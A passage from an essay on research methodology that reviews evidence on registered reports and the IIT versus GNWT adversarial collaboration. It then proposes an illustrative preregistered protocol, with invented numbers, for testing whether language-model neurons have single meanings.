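The best evidence about registered reports comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in the field by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers, randomly sampled from those a search of 633 journals found using variants of "test the hypothesis". The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

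The gap probably has more than one cause. Psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would account for some of the difference without any bias. But a 96% success rate is hard to explain if researchers are testing uncertain ideas and publishing whatever they find. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both.

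Other comparisons, which included ordinary pre-registrations as well as registered reports, found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* cites one in which 64% of pre-registered and 79% of other publications had positive results, and another in which the figures were 48% and 66%. In the first, the median effect was also smaller in the pre-registered work, at 0.16 compared with 0.36. Since the samples differ, these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the guarantee of publication. A lower rate of positive results also doesn't prove that more of the results are true.

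*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity, although researchers sometimes worry that registration leads to dull work.

The few counts available from machine learning are closer to those for registered reports than to those for ordinary papers. Two of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses held. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merging trained models, reports that seven of its original 14 predictions held, four failed and three had mixed results. These numbers are small and come from researchers who chose to register, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of the field would fare.

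### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

The collaboration behind Koch's concession is the closest existing model for a dispute about mechanisms, because the rival theories assign functions to particular parts of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself and is located mainly in the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, a process in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important.

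Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out a plan to test two theories of consciousness in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. The group included leading proponents of both theories. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the two non-invasive methods, they used a third of the data to refine the analysis, registered the refined version, and ran it on the rest.

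| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places, but orientation reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible, at the back | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, and none of 655 prefrontal ones showed both bursts |
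| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The registered measure supported neither theory |

The researchers registered how they would interpret each result. On the first question, for example, a theory passed only if the classifier could read both category and orientation in the area central to that theory. The analysis also found GNWT's double burst at ten electrodes in visual areas, so its absence from the prefrontal cortex is unlikely to be a failure of the method. This check serves the same purpose as testing an interpretability method on a planted mechanism.

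The synchrony result shows why it helps to label analyses as registered or exploratory. The registered measure supported neither theory. Ferrante and colleagues then tried another measure, and with it the electrode data agreed with GNWT and counted against IIT. They present this analysis as exploratory. Without preregistration, a supporter of GNWT could have reported only the second analysis.

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, and did not choose between them. The theories' proponents drew more favourable conclusions. In a discussion published with the paper, IIT's proponents said the results supported their general claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony prediction might have failed because only 12 electrodes covered the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal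 cortex. They also objected that the final analysis had used looser criteria for selecting electrodes than the registered plan. This departure from the plan gave them a legitimate reason to question the result that most damaged their theory.

*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* defends the other theory. It counts the brief prefrontal response to a new image as a successful prediction, and argues that the experiment could not test the theory's central claims. Those claims concern the difference between stimuli people consciously see and ones they don't, but the participants could see every image. The theory's leaders had agreed to this design before the results were known, and had a reason to, since nobody could blame a negative result on a faint image. The objection may still be correct about the theory, but it would have been more convincing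 before the experiment.

Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Koch called the first results "a victory for science", while some researchers thought the project had not meaningfully tested the differences between the theories. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) makes the related criticism that several theories share the predictions that failed, so a failure can count against all of them without distinguishing between them.

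Even IIT and GNWT did not predict opposite results on every question. Activity at the back of the brain could have tracked the duration of the image while the prefrontal cortex produced both bursts, and both theories would then have passed. Rival accounts of a neural network could also both pass if each team registers its favourite prediction and nobody checks whether the other account rules it out.

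*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further joint tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many more places in the brain.

### Do adversaries change their minds?

Researchers seldom give up a theory after an adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 participants in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough.

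Most participants still found the work better than an ordinary project, though harder, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. But the sample strongly favours positive answers, because everyone in it had finished or nearly finished a project, which excludes anyone whose collaboration collapsed before producing results. People whose theory had done badly may also have been less willing to answer.

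Their practical advice would apply to disputes about neural networks without much change. They recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, a written agreement to publish whatever happens, and the involvement of junior researchers who are less committed to either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

### What changes when the subject is a neural network

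In psychology, collecting data takes months, so a plan dated well before the results is good evidence that the researchers didn't know what they would find. The date doesn't show this for a language model that anyone can download, because a researcher could run a test in an afternoon, see that it works and register it the next morning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of model behaviour, deals with this by disclosing which results the researchers had already seen when they registered, but readers have to take that disclosure on trust.

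How the plan is recorded also matters. Some researchers save it in their own files with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. Posting the hash publicly lets the researchers prove later that the plan hasn't changed since, without revealing the plan in advance. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), another study of behaviour, acknowledges that its hashes and dates are local records, not entries in an independent registry. Readers therefore have to take the researchers' word for the date.

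Researchers who study small networks can do better by exploring one set of networks, registering a prediction, and testing it on networks trained afterwards. Bugaud did this with the 300 new models. *Natural Ungrokking* sets aside networks trained from three further random seeds, still unexamined, for a later replication. In the dispute over group multiplication, Wu and colleagues could register a rule for recognising the networks that their account fits, then train another 100. That would remove the doubt about the 55 networks they picked out after seeing where the account failed.

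Researchers are unlikely to retrain a large language model to settle a dispute about one of its circuits, so the unseen test material has to be the inputs. Someone outside both teams can write new prompts after the teams register their predictions, which takes little work. The teams could also register predictions about a model that a company has announced but not yet released, although a failed prediction might only mean that the new model works differently.

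A more basic objection is that much interpretability research is exploration. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have spent weeks examining activations. Nobody could have registered the hypothesis that a network adds numbers by turning them into angles before someone thought of it. This is a good reason not to require registration for every study, but it matters less in a dispute, where the rival hypotheses already exist. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that numerical thresholds can help exploration too. It credits three of its most useful results to thresholds that turned vague disappointments into definite failures. One of these results was that a quick estimate of patching effects correlated negatively with the measured effects late in training.

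Some disagreements aren't ready for a joint experiment because the parties use the same word differently. *Research agenda interpretive debate* makes this point about whether models have goals or motives. It adds that two independent versions of the same steering experiment could give opposite results, because the methods are sensitive to small details of the data. The teams would first have to agree on a definition and a repeatable measurement.

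### An illustrative protocol for the neuron dispute

The question of whether neurons have single meanings is concrete enough for a joint test. The protocol below illustrates one, using invented numbers. It tests only what activates a neuron, so the neuron's effects on the output would need a separate test. It counts neuron poles, as Cammarata's audit did.

Suppose the defenders claim that more than 70% of the poles in a certain language model have one main meaning, and the critics say fewer than 50% do. They choose an arbiter, agree to publish any result, and register these steps:

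1. After registration, the arbiter draws 400 poles at random, so neither team can tailor the plan to them.
2. The arbiter adds 100 fake poles. Each combines two real poles chosen at random and takes the activation of whichever is more active, so it normally has two unrelated meanings.
3. People who don't know which poles are fake study passages that activate each pole strongly, moderately and weakly. One person writes a single description of at most 15 words, with no lists and no "or". Another writes a list of up to five separate triggers.
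4. Once the descriptions are final, the arbiter prepares 400 pairs of new passages for each pole. The teams contribute equal numbers of difficult passages without seeing the activations.
5. A language model reads a description and says which passage in each pair activates the pole more. Guessing would give 50%.
6. A pole passes if the single description gives at least 80% accuracy and is no more than five percentage points worse than the list.

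The fake poles address Nanda's concern that the standard for a single meaning is too loose. The share that pass measures how often an accidental theme meets that standard. The test on new passages should catch most such themes, because a description that merely fits the known triggers will often fail on new ones.

The arbiter should also run step 5 without a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which pre-registered a test on 400 neurons, warns of structural shortcuts in the data used to score explanations. If the language model does much better than 50% without a description, it can find the answer from the passages alone. The arbiter then has to prepare new pairs before anyone sees the other scores.

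If r is the share of real poles that pass and f is the share of fake ones, then

estimated share with one meaning = (r − f) / (1 − f).

The formula assumes that every pole with one meaning passes, and that real poles with several meanings pass as often as the fakes. The teams agree that the defenders' claim succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 70%, and that the critics' claim succeeds if the whole interval is below 50%.

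| Real poles that pass | Fake poles that pass | Estimated share | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 78% | 73–82% | Defenders' claim succeeds |
| 320 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 71% | 65–78% | Undecided |
| 220 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 36% | 25–47% | Critics' claim succeeds |

The same number of real poles pass in the first two rows, but the outcome changes because the describers found a convincing theme in more of the fakes. Without fake poles, the audit result would have been 80% in both cases.

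The formula's assumptions may not hold. The estimate would be too low if a pole has one meaning that nobody managed to put into 15 words. It would be too high if the meanings of a real pole are more alike than those of two poles picked at random, because real mixtures would then pass more often than fake ones. The teams could check for this second problem by adding fake poles made from pairs with similar triggers.

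The experiment would mainly take people's time. Writing 1,000 descriptions at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, while the language model's 600,000 judgements, including those made without a description, would be a routine computation. AI agents could write the descriptions faster, as in the November study by Tigges and colleagues, if the critics accepted that.

The critics might also reject "a 15-word description without lists" as a definition of a single meaning. They would have to raise this objection in the first few meetings, when the teams could still change the rule and nobody knew which side the change would help.
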